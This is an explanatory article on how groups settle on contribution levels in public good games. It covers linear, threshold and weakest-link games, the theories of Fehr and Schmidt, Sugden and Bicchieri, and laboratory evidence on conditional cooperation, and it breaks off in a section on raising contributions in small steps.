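# How Groups Reach Agreed Contribution Levels in Public Good Problems

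## What a public good problem is and what an agreed contribution level means

A public good benefits every member of a group, including those who did not help pay for it. A stable climate is a public good, and so is a flood wall around a town. Because members benefit whether or not they pay, each has a reason to let others pay, and economists call people who do this free riders. Yet many groups do pay for such goods. To do so, their members have to settle on a contribution level, meaning how much each of them gives, and then keep giving it.

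Suppose four households draw water from the same dirty stretch of river, and a day's work by any one of them makes the water cleaner for all four. Each household would rather work and have a clean river than stay at home and have a filthy one, but would most like the other three to clean it. Even if every household is willing to work, they still have to decide how many days to work and whether a pensioner living alone should do as many as a family with two grown sons.

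CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, gives a similar example with numbers, in which four farmers share an irrigation project. Each contribution costs the farmer who makes it $10 and raises the crop on each of the four farms by $8. Kim, one of the farmers, earns $16 by not contributing and $14 by contributing if two of the others contribute. If all four contribute, each earns $22, and if none does, each earns nothing.

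### The linear game

Experimenters reduce such cases to tokens and a common pot. In a linear public good game each of n players starts with the same endowment and decides how much of it to put into the pot, without knowing what the others are doing. Every unit in the pot pays an amount *a* to every player, whoever put it there. A player's payoff is therefore:

own endowment − own contribution + *a* × (total contributions of the group)

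The number *a* must lie between 1/n and 1. If it were above 1, a player would get back more than a unit for each unit given, and would contribute out of self-interest. If it were below 1/n, the group as a whole would lose on every contribution, so nobody should want the good. Some papers describe the same game as one in which the experimenter multiplies the pot by r and shares it equally, so that *a* equals r/n. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) therefore states the condition as r between 1 and n.

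In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) used four players, 20 units each and *a* = 0.4, and many later experimenters have used similar numbers. If all four players give everything, the pot holds 80 and each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. If one player gives nothing and the other three give everything, the free rider keeps 20 and gets 0.4 × 60 = 24 from the pot, for a total of 44, while the three who contributed earn 24 each. If only one player gives everything and the others give nothing, the contributor earns 0.4 × 20 = 8 and the others earn 28 each.

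| Own contribution | Others give 0 in total | Others give 30 in total | Others give 60 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 32 | 44 |
| 10 | 14 | 26 | 38 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 32 |

The top figure in every column is the largest because a player who puts a unit into the pot gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6 whatever the other three do. Giving nothing is therefore what game theorists call the dominant strategy, the best choice for a player whatever the others do.

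The game therefore has only one Nash equilibrium, in which all four players give nothing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice, and "stable" always has that sense below. When all four give nothing, anyone who starts to give loses by it, and from any other set of contributions, at least one player gains by giving less. The social optimum, which is the set of contributions that maximizes the group's total payoff, is for everyone to give all 20, because each unit put in the pot takes 1 from the giver and returns 1.6 to the group as a whole.

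A common level is one that all members are meant to match. If each of the four gives the same amount g, each earns 20 + 0.6g, so a common level of 10 yields 26 and a common level of 20 yields 32. They all rank the possible levels in the same order and prefer the highest. But at a common level of 10, any one of them can earn 32 instead of 26 by giving nothing, and at a common level of 20 the gain from giving nothing is twice as large. In the linear game, then, identical players can immediately identify the best level, and their only difficulty is keeping to it.

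The account so far assumes that players care only about their own money, which isn't always true. If a group's members like to do their part when others do theirs, they are in effect playing a different game, as *Earth stewardship* points out for nations facing climate change. The account also assumes that every unit contributed does the same amount of good, but the first few days of work on a river may change little and the next few a great deal. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) shows that a group can face quite different kinds of game when returns vary in this way.

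### Games with more than one stable outcome

If hiring a dredger for the river costs 40 units, contributions of 39 units buy nothing. This is a threshold game, in which the group gets the good only if total contributions reach a set target. Cadsby and Maynes (1999) state the rules in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*. Each player has an endowment E and contributes any part of it, and if the group's total reaches the target T, every player receives a reward R. Contributions above the target bring nothing extra, and contributions are lost if the total falls short. The target is larger than any one player's endowment, so nobody can reach it alone.

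Suppose the four households each have 20 units, and each gets a reward of 30 if their payments reach a target of 40. If each pays 10, each ends with 20 − 10 + 30 = 40. This is stable because a household that pays less makes the project fail and ends with 20 at most, while one that pays more gains nothing from the extra. Paying nothing is also stable, at 20 each, because a household that pays alone loses its money. Payments of 16, 12, 8 and 4 also add up to 40, and they leave the households with 34, 38, 42 and 46. Again, nobody gains by changing only their own payment. Cadsby and Maynes show that any division that exactly meets the target is stable as long as no player pays more than the reward is worth to them, so there are infinitely many stable divisions when players can contribute any fraction of a unit. Each of these divisions gives the four households 160 units in total, so the social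 optimum doesn't determine which one they should pick.

The equal split has the advantage of standing out, and an option that people expect one another to choose for that reason is called a focal point. An equal split isn't always available. Palfrey and Rosenthal, in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analysed games in which each person either pays a fixed sum or pays nothing. If the households can pay only 20 or 0, two of them have to pay while the other two ride free, and all six possible pairs of payers are stable. Refunding the money when the group misses the target makes it safer to contribute, but it doesn't settle which pair should pay.

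Even two players can face this difficulty. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants had to recycle 84 items between them, more than either could recycle alone. A split of 42 each is stable, and so is a split of 28 and 56.

In the weakest-link game, the group's benefit depends on the lowest contribution made by any member. For example, an invasive weed on river banks always spreads back from the worst-kept bank, however carefully the neighbours have weeded theirs. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared this rule with the usual one, under which contributions add up. The standard illustration is Hirshleifer's low-lying island, where the sea comes in over the lowest dyke. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that a nervous islander can build a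 dyke around their own land and stop depending on the neighbours. On a square island with two owners, that takes three side-lengths of dyke instead of two. The objection is fair and applies to other goods too, because a good strictly follows the weakest-link rule only where members have no such private way out.

A much-used laboratory version comes from Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, whose payoff table Devetag and Ortmann, in *When and Why?*, reproduce. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7, and the payoffs in the table fit a simple formula:

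0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number anyone picks) − 0.10 × (own number)

If everybody picks 7, each earns 1.30. If everybody picks 1, each earns 0.70. A player who goes one step above the lowest number pays an extra 0.10 for no benefit, and a player who drops one step below the common number saves 0.10 but loses 0.20. So all seven common levels are stable, and everybody prefers the higher ones. There is no free riding in this game. Risk holds players back, because someone who picks 7 earns only 0.10 if a single other player picks 1, whereas picking 1 guarantees 0.70.

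Results from one of these games can't be assumed to hold in another. Abele and Stasser, in *Continuous versus Step-Level Public Good Games*, note that social psychologists have mostly run threshold games, and that these games violate common assumptions about public good games as a whole.

### Failing to cooperate and failing to coordinate

A group can end up with a dirty river through a cooperation failure or a coordination failure. In a cooperation failure, members don't want to contribute because each does better by holding back, even when the others contribute. In a coordination failure, members are willing to contribute if the others do, but they don't settle on the same level or division of contributions. A coordination problem is a situation with several equilibria, in which members must settle on the same one.

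The two differ in whether a member who is certain that everybody else will pay their share does better by paying too. Paying is better in the threshold and weakest-link games, but not in the linear game, where free riding earns 44 and paying earns 32.

Devetag and Ortmann warn that authors use the term "coordination failure" in two senses. Some mean that players miss every equilibrium. In the dredger example, suppose three households pay 10 and the fourth, thinking 8 a fair share for a smaller family, pays 8. The total is only 38, so the dredger never comes, and the households are left with 10, 10, 10 and 12, which is worse than if none of them had paid. Others, including Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, mean that players settle on a poorer equilibrium than they could have reached, such as everybody picking 1 in the weakest-link game. The two problems need different remedies, since the households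 need a rule for dividing the bill, while the players stuck at 1 need a reason to trust that everyone will move up together.

People often disagree about which kind of problem a real group faces. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that climate change could be either a coordination problem or a cooperation problem. If countries know the threshold for catastrophe, and the benefits of avoiding it far exceed the costs, staying on the safe side is an equilibrium, and a treaty only has to help countries choose it over the bad one. If the benefits are smaller, the only equilibrium is on the wrong side of the threshold, and a treaty has to enforce cuts that each country would rather not make. Barrett finds that uncertainty about the threshold usually has the same effect, because an extra tonne of cuts then only slightly reduces the chance of catastrophe, so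 countries again have a reason to free ride. These results come from a model with identical countries. Carrozzo Magli and Manfredi, in *Coordination games vs prisoner’s dilemma in sustainability games*, criticise recent work that treats most climate and sustainability problems as coordination games. If those problems are really cooperation problems, an agreement that only aligns expectations will not hold.

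### What a group can agree on

A group has an agreed contribution level when its members expect a certain contribution from one another and act on that expectation. They may reach it by talking, voting or signing a treaty, or they may watch what others give without ever communicating. The agreement may or may not be binding.

Groups also differ in what they agree on. The simplest agreement is a fixed amount, such as 8 units from every household. If two households have 30 units and two have 10, this raises 32 units. A group can also agree on a share of what each household has. A 40 per cent share raises the same 32 units, with each richer household giving 12 and each poorer one giving 4. Both count as a common level, but richer households will probably prefer the fixed amount and poorer ones the share.

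Members can also agree on a group total and a burden-sharing rule, which is a formula for dividing the total among them. A total alone doesn't settle how much each member should contribute. In *Global Carbon Pricing*, Cramton, MacKay and colleagues (2017) criticize the 2015 Paris climate agreement on these grounds, because governments accepted a collective temperature goal but each chose its own contribution, and the contributions did not add up to the goal. The earlier Kyoto Protocol had slightly more structure because countries stated their commitments relative to 1990 emissions, but those commitments ranged from large cuts to large increases.

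Finally, members can agree on a minimum price. Each household could charge itself at least 2 units for every sack of rubbish it tips into the river, or each country could charge at least a set amount for every tonne of carbon dioxide. All members commit to the same minimum, but how much each one cuts back depends on how cheaply it can do so. Most contributors to *Global Carbon Pricing* favour a minimum carbon price, largely because negotiators would have to settle only one number instead of a target for every country. The book advocates this approach, but two contributors, Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole, prefer an international market in emission permits, which they argue is easier to monitor.

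### The kinds of evidence

Theorists derive what players would do from the payoffs and an assumption about what players want, so their conclusions are certain only if that assumption holds. In laboratory experiments, volunteers play these games for real money. Fehr and Gächter's participants, for example, sat at computers in anonymous groups of four. Because the experimenter controls the rules, a difference in behaviour between two versions of a game can be traced to the rule that changed, though the players are often students and the stakes are small. Field studies observe people who depend on a real river or forest, in places that differ in many ways at once. Treaty records cover the largest public goods, but treaties are few and states choose which ones to join. Researchers can simulate a group of artificial agents thousands of times, but the results depend heavily on how they built the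 agents. Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for work on how communities manage common resources, combined several of these methods. According to CORE Econ, she did so partly because she was dissatisfied with the standard theory of repeated self-interested play, which could explain why a village kept its irrigation system going but could equally have explained the system's collapse.

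## Theory: why many contribution levels can be stable

In the linear game, if players care only about their own money, the only stable outcome is that nobody contributes. To explain why real groups do better, theorists can change the payoffs or assume that players want something besides money. Either change can turn the cooperation problem into a coordination problem, in which a range of contribution levels is stable.

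### Payoffs that make each contribution count

A threshold can do this even when the players aren't generous, as the dredger example showed. Palfrey and Rosenthal prove that when each person pays either a fixed sum or nothing, it is always an equilibrium for the efficient number of people to pay, whether or not they get a refund if the good isn't provided.

A refund also adds stable outcomes in which the good isn't provided. Suppose the dredger costs 60 units, so three of the four households must each pay their 20, but only one offers to. Without a refund, that household loses its money and would do better to keep it, so the outcome isn't stable. With a refund, it gets the money back, and no other household can bring the number of payers to three by itself, so nobody gains by changing.

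Households may also decide at random whether to pay. Suppose the target is again 40, which two payers can meet, and nobody knows which two should pay. With a refund, in one equilibrium each household pays with a probability of about 0.30, because at that probability paying and not paying give the same expected payoff, about 26.6 units. If exactly two households paid every time, the average payoff would be 40, but in this equilibrium at least two pay only about 35 per cent of the time. Palfrey and Rosenthal show that these random equilibria disappear as the group grows large.

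Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, let people give any amount. Their example is a streetlight. Everyone hands money to a collector, who builds the light if the total covers the cost and otherwise returns every contribution. In one of their cases, scaled up here, the light costs 100 and each of two neighbours values it at 60. As with the dredger, any split that exactly meets the cost and in which neither neighbour pays more than 60 is stable, and so is giving nothing. The outcome is also stable whenever each neighbour offers 40 or less, because either one would have to pay at least 60 in total to get the light built.

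To rule out these failures, Bagnoli and Lipman need a refinement, an extra condition that an equilibrium must meet to count as reasonable play. Perfect equilibrium, a well-known refinement, requires each player's choice to remain the best one when the others might, with some tiny probability, make a mistake. This condition is too weak. Suppose each neighbour expects the other to give nothing, and thinks the other's most likely mistake is to give the full 100. Then giving nothing is still best, because a contribution is either too small to fund the light or goes towards a light the other has already paid for.

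That slip is strange, though, because nobody has a reason to pay 100 for something worth 60 to them. Giving 60 or more is a dominated choice, meaning that some smaller contribution is never worse and sometimes better. Bagnoli and Lipman therefore rule out dominated choices first, even as possible mistakes, and then require the equilibrium to be robust to the mistakes that remain. They call the result an undominated perfect equilibrium. Each neighbour now knows that the other will give less than 60, so an offer of 40 or less can never get the light built, while a slightly larger offer might. Both therefore offer more than 40. If the two offers still fell short of 100, either neighbour could gain by raising their own offer to cover the gap, since their total contribution would still be less than 60. In equilibrium, the offers therefore add up to exactly 100.

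They prove the same result for any number of people. When the light is worth more to the group than it costs, the surviving outcomes are exactly those in which it is built and nobody pays more than it is worth to them. Economists call this set of outcomes the core, meaning that no subgroup could do better by acting on its own. The refinement rules out every outcome in which the light is not built, but in the two-person example it still allows every split of the cost from 40 and 60 to 60 and 40.

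The result depends on the good being a single unit. Suppose the two neighbours can buy one light for 100 or two for 230, and each values the first at 100 and the second at 70. The second light is worth 140 to the pair and adds 130 to the cost, so they should buy both. But if they do, at least one neighbour pays 115 or more. That neighbour could pay 100 less and lose only the second light, which they value at 70. So the neighbours don't pay for both lights in any equilibrium of a single collection. Bagnoli and Lipman avoid this problem by collecting for one light at a time and stopping at the first round that falls short, but they need a more demanding refinement, in which choices must be robust to every possible pattern of small mistakes.

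So self-interest sustains contributions only if a small cut by one person causes a large loss of the good. The economist Robert Sugden, in *Suckers, Free Riders, and Public Goods*, objects that many public goods aren't like this. A city can have slightly more or less parkland, and people's enjoyment rises smoothly with the area, so a park fund that relied on self-interested donors would have the usual free-rider problem. The political philosopher Anthony de Jasay, whose argument Sugden was criticising, replies in *Indivisibility, Probability and Game Theory* that this only restates the disputed claim that public goods present a prisoner's dilemma (the two-player version of the cooperation problem). The case of the two lights supports Sugden when people make a single collection. But a group can sometimes create the steps itself, by raising money for one park at a time and buying nothing until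 it has the full price.

Bagnoli and Lipman also assume that everyone knows what the light costs and what it is worth to everyone else. They argue that a small amount of missing information would not much affect the case of a single light. Uncertainty about the cost can matter more. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* shows that when people must contribute before they know the cost, every Nash equilibrium often provides too little of the good. For some distributions of the cost, even a tiny amount of uncertainty causes this. Even with full information, people may not reason as the refinement supposes. Bagnoli, Ben-David and McKee (1992), in *Voluntary provision of public goods*, ran experiments on the game with several units to test whether they do.

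### Members who dislike unequal outcomes

If the good does grow smoothly, the linear game is a fair model of it, and an explanation of stable contributions has to come from what people want. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, suppose that some people dislike earning less than others and also, usually to a smaller degree, dislike earning more. Player i, who earns the money amount xᵢ in a group of n, has the utility:

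Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ × [1/(n−1)] × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ × [1/(n−1)] × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Each sum runs over all the other players j. α measures the aversion to being behind and multiplies the average amount by which the others are ahead, counting zero for anyone who isn't. β measures the aversion to being ahead and multiplies the average amount by which the others are behind, again counting zero for anyone who isn't. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. In a pair, someone with a β of 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. Someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw a dollar away to be less far ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible.

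Suppose such people play the linear game and all but one of them give the same amount g. A remaining player who gives one unit less than g keeps that unit and loses *a* from the pot, a net gain of 1 − *a*. The others also lose *a*, so the player ends up one unit ahead of each of them, which lowers the player's utility by β. Giving less is therefore worthwhile only if 1 − *a* is greater than β, that is, if *a* + β is less than 1. Giving one unit more than g is never worthwhile, since it costs 1 − *a* and puts the player one unit behind everyone else. If *a* + β exceeds 1 for every member, nobody gains by moving away from g. This holds for any g, so any common level from zero to the full endowment is an equilibrium.

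With *a* = 0.4 and β = 0.7, a player who gives one unit less gains 0.6 but loses 0.7. The table shows a player's utility in the four-player game with endowments of 20 and α = 1.

| Own contribution | Others give 0 each | Others give 10 each | Others give 20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| 10 | 4 | 26 | 31 |
| 20 | −12 | 10 | 32 |

Here a player's best choice in each column is to match the others, whereas giving nothing earned the most money in every column. All four players prefer the outcome in which everyone gives 20, but a player who expects the others to give nothing does best by giving nothing too.

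This depends on everybody having a high enough β. Suppose one of the four cares only about money and gives nothing, while the other three each give g. A contributor who gives one unit less still saves 0.6. They also end up one unit less far behind the free rider, which is worth α/3, or 0.33 if α is 1. But they move one unit ahead of the other two contributors, which lowers their utility by 2β/3, or 0.47 if β is 0.7. The total gain of 0.93 exceeds this loss, so the three contributors won't keep giving any positive amount.

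For k members who always free ride, Fehr and Schmidt show that the remaining members can sustain positive contributions if each of them satisfies

k/(n−1) < (*a* + β − 1)/(α + β)

The fraction on the right is always below *a*/2, because β is less than 1 and α is at least as large as β. If k/(n−1) is greater than *a*/2, the only equilibrium is zero contributions. With *a* = 0.4 the limit is 0.2, so one selfish member in a group of four, which makes k/(n−1) one third, is enough to rule out contributions. Members with a β of 0.7 and an α of 1 would keep contributing alongside one free rider only in a group of nineteen or more. Members with a high α, who most hate being exploited, are also the hardest to keep contributing.

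Members who dislike inequality can sustain contributions if members can punish one another. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, everyone sees what the others gave and can then pay a cost c to take one unit away from another member. A member who dislikes being behind strongly enough will pay to bring a free rider down to their own level. The others can foresee this, so no one gains by free riding. In a group of four, one member with an α of 4 and a β of at least 1 − *a* is enough to make every common level from zero to the full endowment stable, even if the other three care only about money, provided that c is below about 0.27.

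Fehr and Schmidt take their numbers from a different game, the ultimatum game, to answer the objection that they explain cooperation by adding a taste for it. In that game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. From the offers that people make and refuse, Fehr and Schmidt estimate that 30 per cent of people have a β of 0, 30 per cent have 0.25, and 40 per cent have 0.6. In a typical linear game with four players and *a* = 0.5, cooperation needs all four to have a β of 0.6, and the chance of that is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent. This fits the experiments they collected fairly well, since 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the last round.

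The fit is less impressive for the game with punishment. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that 61.1 per cent of randomly drawn groups of four meet their conditions for full cooperation, and in the experiment about 80 per cent of participants cooperated fully. But *a* was 0.4 in that experiment, so an enforcer needs a β of at least 0.6, and an offer of half in the ultimatum game shows only that the proposer's β is above 0.5. If Fehr and Schmidt had set the highest β at 0.55, which fits the ultimatum offers equally well, no group would have met the conditions.

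Results from the dictator game also contradict the formula directly. In this game, one player decides how much of a sum to hand over, and the formula implies that everyone hands over either half or nothing. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60 per cent of people chose something in between. Fehr and Schmidt reply that a curved version of the aversion to being ahead would fix this without changing the main results for public good games. That is probably true, but a more flexible formula is also easier to fit to whatever people do. The better test, which they propose themselves, is to estimate each person's α and β in one game and use them to predict what that person does in another.

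The formula also requires an assumption about whom people compare themselves with. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people in the laboratory compare themselves with everyone in their group, and that equal payoffs are the fair outcome. Their later handbook chapter (Fehr and Schmidt 2006) discusses both the choice of comparison group and whether people care about equality or efficiency. These assumptions matter most when members are unequal to begin with. *A Mechanism of Proportional Contributions for Public Good Games* (Beigpoor Shahrivar, Duesterhoeft and colleagues 2023) reviews models of climate coalitions in which countries dislike inequality. In these models, even a coalition of all countries can be stable if they are identical, but if they differ, inequality aversion helps little unless rich countries also transfer income to poor ones.

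### A duty to match what others give

In *Reciprocity*, Sugden (1984) thinks that no theory in which people maximise something will explain voluntary giving. He observes that someone who simply values a public good will give less when others give more, since the good is already there. Assuming that people are altruistic doesn't solve the problem, because other people's welfare then becomes another public good that each person would like somebody else to pay for. Sugden suggests instead that people pursue their own interests within moral limits, and that most of them believe free riding is wrong.

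One possible moral rule is that you should contribute whatever you would want everyone to contribute, regardless of what others do. Sugden finds this too demanding, because it would oblige you to contribute for the benefit of people who refuse to do anything for you. The principle of reciprocity is weaker, because it never requires you to do more than the others. If everyone else in a group whose efforts benefit you makes at least a certain effort, and you would want every member, including yourself, to do at least that much, then you must do so too.

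In the river example, suppose that each day's work is worth 1 to every household, and that the effort of working q days lowers the worker's own payoff by q²/2. A household that thinks only of itself works one day, because the effort of a second day would outweigh its benefit to that household. If it could choose one number of days for all four households, it would choose four, which maximises 4q − q²/2. Under the principle of reciprocity, any common level from one day to four is an equilibrium. At two days each, for example, nobody may do less, because the other three are doing two and every household would like everyone to do at least two. Nobody has to do more, because nobody else does. Each household's payoff is 6 at two days and 8 at four.

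Only the top of this range is efficient. At every lower level, all four would contribute more if they knew that the others would, but nobody has a duty to go first. Sugden calls this the assurance problem, and concludes that moral people can solve the free-rider problem but won't necessarily do so. He defends this conclusion by pointing out that voluntary groups often fail, and that any good theory has to allow for both success and failure.

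A free rider does less harm in Sugden's theory than in Fehr and Schmidt's model. Sugden lets any collection of people count as a group, including just the contributors, so one household's refusal to work doesn't release the other three from their duties to one another. In the river example, those three can still sustain any common level from one to three days of work. The two theories therefore make quite different predictions about the other members of a group known to contain one committed free rider.

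Differences in taste do more harm. Sugden proves that an efficient outcome is possible only if all members would choose the same uniform contribution level. Otherwise the keenest members give less than they would like everyone to give, because the others wouldn't match them and, under the principle, wouldn't have to. Sugden therefore conjectures that communities with similar incomes and tastes supply public goods better.

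The weak point of Sugden's theory is that it leaves open whether "effort" means hours worked, money given or money as a share of income. Sugden admits that this makes the theory hard to test against data on charitable giving, and proposes looking at a small group with similar incomes and different tastes, where these meanings roughly coincide. If the theory is right, contributions in such a group should bunch below a ceiling, because hardly anyone will give much more than the next person.

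Sugden's later paper *Reciprocity as mutual benefit* ties the duty more closely to a shared expectation. It defines reciprocity as playing one's expected part in interactions that benefit everyone involved, in contrast to the more common idea of rewarding kindness and punishing unkindness. This kind of reciprocity can be a social norm, and members of a society have a common interest in spreading it. But people can play their expected part only if they already agree on what it is.

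### Norms that change the game

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri bases an account of social norms on such expectations. The account starts with mixed-motive games, such as the linear game, in which members' interests conflict but all could gain by cooperating. A convention, such as driving on the left, solves a problem that was a coordination problem from the start. In a mixed-motive game, however, people do better by breaking the rule even when everyone else keeps it. Bicchieri argues that people prefer to follow such a rule if they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others think they ought to. When both conditions hold, each person wants to follow the rule, and the game has become a coordination game. Otherwise, people go back to playing the original game.

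Bicchieri also gives a formula for this, in which breaking a norm lowers a player's payoff by k times the largest loss the breach causes anyone else, where k is how much the player cares about the norm. In the linear game with *a* = 0.4, a player who withholds a unit gains 0.6, and each of the others loses 0.4. The player therefore complies if 0.4k is greater than 0.6, or k is above 1.5. This holds whether the norm is to give 5 units or 20. If nobody expects the norm to be followed, withholding doesn't count as a breach, so giving nothing is also stable.

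People in these formulas don't compare incomes, so the theory doesn't need an assumption about who is in the comparison group. It does need an assumption about which rule people have in mind, and it takes their concern for that rule as given. In Bicchieri's formula, that concern is the number k. In *Norms as Equilibria*, Lahno (2016) surveys theories in which a norm is a device for selecting one equilibrium among several, including Bicchieri's and that of the economist Herbert Gintis, who likens a norm to a choreographer assigning each dancer a part. Lahno considers these the most sophisticated of their kind, but argues that a pure theory of rational choice can't explain why a norm motivates anyone.

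The usefulness of a norm also doesn't explain why it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* entry notes that the good a norm does is usually not the reason it arose, and that many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular. A village might therefore follow a norm of one day's work on the river for generations, although every household would be better off if each worked four.

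### What the theory leaves open

None of these models predicts a single contribution level. Two neighbours who reason as Bagnoli and Lipman suppose will get their streetlight, but one may pay 58 and the other 42, or the reverse. Four players who strongly dislike earning more than the others may all give 20, or all give 3. Households with a duty to reciprocate may each work one day, or each work four.

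Fehr and Schmidt argue for the top of the range in the game with punishment. They expect full contribution to be a focal point because it is the only outcome that is both efficient and equal for everyone. This is plausible for identical players in a laboratory, who can all see the same best outcome. It is much less plausible for the pensioner and the family with two grown sons, because equal days would not mean equal sacrifice for them. Fehr and Schmidt themselves expect cooperation to become impossible, even with punishment, if the good is worth much more to some members than to others.

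The many equilibria also make the models hard to refute. Inequality aversion, reciprocity and a norm of giving that amount can each explain why a group settles at 5 units out of 20, and each can also explain why a group settles at 20. Experimenters therefore can't tell the theories apart by observing where groups settle. They learn more by disturbing a group, for example by adding a member who never gives or by changing what members believe the others will do, and seeing whether the rest keep giving the same amount or give less.

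## Laboratory groups that play repeatedly without talking

A group can settle on a contribution level without talking if its members watch what the others give and adjust. To study this, experimenters have the same people play a linear public good game for several rounds, usually telling them the group's average contribution after each one. In most groups, contributions start well above zero, the level expected from purely self-interested players, and then fall towards it.

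In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues ran fourteen versions of a ten-round game with 5,160 participants at four German universities. In groups of eight with a return on giving of *a* = 0.25, members gave an average of 41.8 per cent of their money in the first round and 12.6 per cent in the last. The amounts varied with group size and the return on giving, but giving fell in every version. First-round averages ranged from 25 to 42 per cent, and last-round averages from 3 to 18 per cent.

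### Matching that falls slightly short

In 2001, the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr published a method for measuring how a person's giving depends on what others give. Four players with 20 units each play a linear game with *a* = 0.4. Each player chooses an ordinary contribution and also fills in a schedule of how much they would give if the other three gave 0 on average, 1 on average, and so on up to 20. One player is then picked at random, and that player's schedule sets their contribution according to the average ordinary contribution of the other three. Either decision might therefore count for real money. The players meet only once, so nobody can gain by encouraging the others to give more later.

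Half of the 44 participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. 30 per cent were free riders, who wrote zero on every line. The rest followed other patterns, such as giving more up to a point and less beyond it. In *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2020) compare these shares with those in their own study and in two later studies by Fischbacher and colleagues, from 2010 and 2012.

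| Study | Participants | Free riders | Conditional cooperators | Exact matchers (also counted as conditional cooperators) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) | 44 | 30% | 50% | 9% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) | 140 | 23% | 52% | 9% |
| Fischbacher and colleagues (2012) | 136 | 15% | 71% | 11% |
| Fallucchi and colleagues | 148 | 22% | 53% | 7% |

Conditional cooperators are people whose contribution schedules rise reliably with the others' average, however slowly. About a quarter of people match that average one for one or nearly so, and many conditional cooperators give noticeably less than the others do.

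This shortfall is enough to produce the decline. If every member of a group gave seven-eighths of the previous round's average, giving would fall from 41.8 per cent to 12.6 per cent by the tenth round, as it did in the German groups of eight. Giving also declines under exact matching if one member is a free rider. Suppose three exact matchers start by giving 9 each and the fourth member gives nothing. Each matcher sees that the others gave 6 on average, so all three give 6 in the next round, and then 4.

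Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) also looked at what players expected the others to give. According to the summary by Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues in *CO2 Emission Reduction*, expectations fall as contributions fall, but contributions decline because people prefer to give a little less than the others. If people gave exactly what they expected from the others, and their expectations were right, the level would hold. The theory explains why contributions fall, but not why one group starts at 8 units and another at 12.

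### Matching or confusion

The biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West have argued that participants aren't expressing any concern for others. They think many people don't realise at first that giving loses them money. These people give something in the first round, see what happens to their earnings, and learn to give less. In a 2012 experiment, Burton-Chellew and West told some participants nothing about what the others in their group gave, told some how much the others gave, and told some how much each member earned as well. In *The Cooperation Puzzle*, a student review of twenty experiments, Piven and Patel (2025) report that the people with the fullest information gave the least. Burton-Chellew and West reason that if people gave in order to benefit others, seeing the benefit shouldn't have made them give less.

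That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants who saw everyone's earnings also saw that the free riders earned the most. This would discourage conditional cooperators as much as it would teach confused participants that they could earn more by giving less. Withholding all feedback doesn't separate the two explanations either, because participants need some information about the results both to learn from their earnings and to match what others gave. In the few experiments without feedback, giving has sometimes declined and sometimes held steady.

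A better test is a game in which copying others is sometimes a clear mistake. Fallucchi and Turocy's group ran one at the University of East Anglia. Their 148 participants filled in schedules for the linear game, where a player earns most by keeping all 20 tokens, and for three games where giving some tokens earned more. In the first of these three, a player earned most by giving 7 tokens whatever the others gave. In the second, the best amount fell from 9 to 4 as the others' average rose from 0 to 20, and in the third it rose from 4 to 11. Players who gave less than the best amount reduced both their own earnings and the rest of the group's. In the first game, for example, someone who simply copied the others would give 2 tokens when they gave 2, although giving 7 would have left everyone better off.

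Most of those who had matched closely in the linear game didn't do this. They generally matched the others only when matching didn't leave everyone worse off than some other choice would have. The free riders were also consistent, typically choosing the amount that earned them the most in every game. Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that close matchers understand the incentives and follow a social norm of doing as much as others do, where that norm does some good. They find that none of confusion, inequality aversion or "warm glow" (the pleasure of giving for its own sake) explains the pattern. The behaviour is much like what Sugden's theory predicts, in which people pursue their own interests unless a duty to match the others requires more of them.

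But the same data suggest that confusion did matter in the earlier experiments. The East Anglia screens showed what each token was worth if kept and if given, whereas the earlier participants typed numbers into boxes. In the linear game, the close matchers' ordinary contributions averaged 6.1 tokens, compared with 10.2 in the three Fischbacher studies. Only 6 per cent of the free riders gave anything in their ordinary contribution, compared with 22 per cent in the earlier experiments. The participants were different people, so the screens may not account for the whole gap. Still, some of the giving in the first round of a typical experiment is probably error, so early rounds overstate how much conditional cooperators want to give, even though their willingness to cooperate is real. Part of the later decline is probably people correcting that error.

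### Raising contributions in small steps

A conditional cooperator in an ordinary linear game has to choose how much to contribute before seeing what anyone else does. The economist Thomas Schelling described the same difficulty with two people who would each give a large sum to the Red Cross if the other did. His solution was for them to take turns giving small amounts, so that neither has ever given much more than the other.

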